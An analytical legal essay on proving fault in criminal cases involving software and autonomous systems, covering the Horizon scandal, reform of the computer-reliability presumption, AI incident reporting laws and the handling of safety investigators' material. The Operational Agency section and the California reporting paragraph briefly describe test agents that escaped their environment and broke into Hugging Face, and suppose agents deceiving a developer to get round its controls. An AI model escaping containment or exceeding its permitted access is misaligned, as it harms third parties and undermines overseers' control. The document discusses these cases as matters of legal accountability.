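Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted people who ran local post offices of theft, fraud and false accounting because faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions at more than 900. Appeal courts overturned some of them, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in May 2024.

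Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer-produced document in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that this requirement "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly. If a defendant can show that it may not have been, the party relying on its output has to prove that it was.

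Evidence of a fault is usually inside the system, which makes it hard for a defendant to get. Seema Misra's lawyers tried repeatedly to get more Horizon data before her trial in 2010, but they did not see the log of known errors kept by Fujitsu, which supplied the software. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls rebutting the presumption that a computer was working properly "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive".

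A person who supervises an autonomous system could face the same problem. Suppose a car's log records a warning twelve seconds before a crash, but the driver swears that no alarm sounded. The court would start by presuming that the computer worked, although the carmaker wrote the software and has an interest in blaming the driver. A carmaker on trial could challenge its own log much more easily because it has access to the system, so the presumption does the most harm to people who lack that access.

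The government began to reconsider the rule in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) proposed limiting any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as video and text messages. A self-driving car's log would contain both kinds of evidence, since the camera footage is recorded but the software generates the label "bicycle".

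On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, moved an amendment to abolish the presumption. Under her amendment, courts could still have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew it after talks with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the rules of procedure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Another peer, Lord Arbuthnot, pointed out that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

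The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, was wary of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if that were required. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers, but the drafts concern compliance with existing law on hearsay and computer evidence, so they appear to leave the presumption unchanged. The committee's next amendments, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the hearsay rules.

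The committee's worry is reasonable for emails and till receipts, but Chakrabarti's text would have required proof only where someone had a reasonable challenge. Probable Futures, a British research project on AI in law enforcement, suggested three tiers of scrutiny, with complex probabilistic AI in its own tier. Under either approach, courts would not have to test every text message. In the March debate, which Parallel Parliament also records, Baroness Kidron asked how accused people can contest an error without proper access to the system that made it. Neither approach fully answers her question. A right to inspect the software may matter more to the accused than who has the burden of proof.

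### What people knew

Once the prosecutor has a reliable record of the system, they must use other documents to connect the system to a person. Version histories show who changed the software, approval forms show who released it, and orders show who authorised a launch.

Knowledge is harder to prove. Suppose the army's document system shows that the commander's account had the engineer's sixty-page report open for eleven seconds. That is poor evidence that the commander saw the 10% figure. A message in which the commander asked "How bad is it at dusk?" would be far better. A document's date also matters, because a test report written after the strike can show that the munition was dangerous but not that anyone knew it at the time.

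A log that nobody read does not prove what people knew. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, its Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The recording proved where the aircraft was, but investigators had to ask the crew what they had believed. Unread data may still support a charge of negligence if someone had a duty to check them.

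### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using a system's features as evidence of fault in the people behind it, without making AI a legal person. A court would examine the choices of the system's developers, deployers and users, and draw a causal diagram to divide responsibility among them.

| What the court examines | What it is evidence of | The minibus | The attack on Hugging Face |
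|---|---|---|---|
| The system's goals | Intent | Hitting military vehicles | Completing a test task |
| Its predictions | Foresight | Any low confidence score for the dusk image | Any warning about a break-in in the agents' records |
| Its safety design | Care | Nothing prevented a launch at dusk | The agents could escape from the test environment |

Mukherjee and Chang describe a system's goal as the "encoded, operational will of its human creators". That description fits the Alien Chat case, where the developers had written instructions allowing explicit content, but not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted the agents to finish a task, and the agents found the break-in as a way to do it. Saying that the staff intended the break-in would assume what the prosecution has to prove. Mukherjee and Chang rely partly on the Bank of New England case, but the court there combined the knowledge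 of human employees.

Predictions are useful evidence if somebody saw them. An operator whose screen showed a 55% chance that the vehicle was military had a clear warning that it might not be. If the figure appeared only in a file, it might show that the developer should have known of the danger, which at most supports negligence. Mukherjee and Chang would go further and treat developers as knowing the risks described in the training data. That seems too broad. Large language models are trained on much of the public internet, which describes almost every known danger, so hardly any harm would be unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang accept that courts would still have to work out the limits.

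Safety design is the most convincing part of the proposal because courts already examine it. Uber's braking delay and disabled emergency brakes, for example, are good evidence of how careful the company was. The article's five case studies all concern civil or constitutional law, where the standard of proof is lower or the legal question is different. In a criminal trial, the proposal would work best as a list of information to demand: the training objectives, the risk scores, the safety settings and the name of whoever approved each one.

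### Reporting duties and secrecy

Some laws require companies to record evidence before a prosecutor asks for it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone may have died because of the system. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. These rules exclude military systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

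Since January 2026, California has required developers of such models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

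These reports help prosecutors prove when a company knew of a danger, because a company that reports one in March can hardly deny knowing about it in April. A false report can itself lead to a criminal charge, as deception did for Boeing. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal regulator. A year later it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

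Without such a duty, investigators often depend on the company to tell them what records exist. In the Benavides case, Tesla said for years it could not find important data from the crash. An expert for the claimants recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then found a copy on its servers. Its lawyers said it had not deliberately hidden anything. Prosecutors can use search warrants and subpoenas, but they need to know what to ask for and may need the company's engineers to interpret the data. A European civil court can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence, but a criminal court cannot simply presume guilt.

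Military secrecy is harder to overcome. American judges can let the government replace classified evidence with a summary, but if the defence needs the original and the government refuses to release it, the judge may dismiss the charge. The ICC has even less power to obtain secret evidence, because it depends on states for most of its evidence and the Rome Statute lets them object to disclosures that would harm their national security.

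### Safety investigators and prosecutors

Air accident investigators work under international rules that make prevention their only purpose. Witnesses are more likely to admit mistakes if their words will not be used to convict them, and those admissions can save lives. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors with a similar no-blame role. Prosecutors want the same evidence, but a promise of confidentiality may keep them from getting it.

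An English case offers a sensible compromise. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show and killed eleven people. The police asked for the accident investigators' material, and in 2016 the High Court released the cockpit film but not the pilot's statements to the investigators. Releasing the statements might have discouraged other pilots from speaking, whereas the film existed whether or not the pilot cooperated. A jury later acquitted the pilot of manslaughter.

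Under the same approach, prosecutors of a case involving an autonomous system would get the logs, software versions and emails written before the accident, while what engineers tell safety investigators afterwards would be protected. Prosecutors would lose some of their best evidence of what people knew, but they could still question the engineers, who would be free to remain silent. An internal review is harder to classify because it may contain both original test data and candid admissions. A court could release the data and withhold the admissions, as long as the company could not make an old document confidential by attaching it to a new review.
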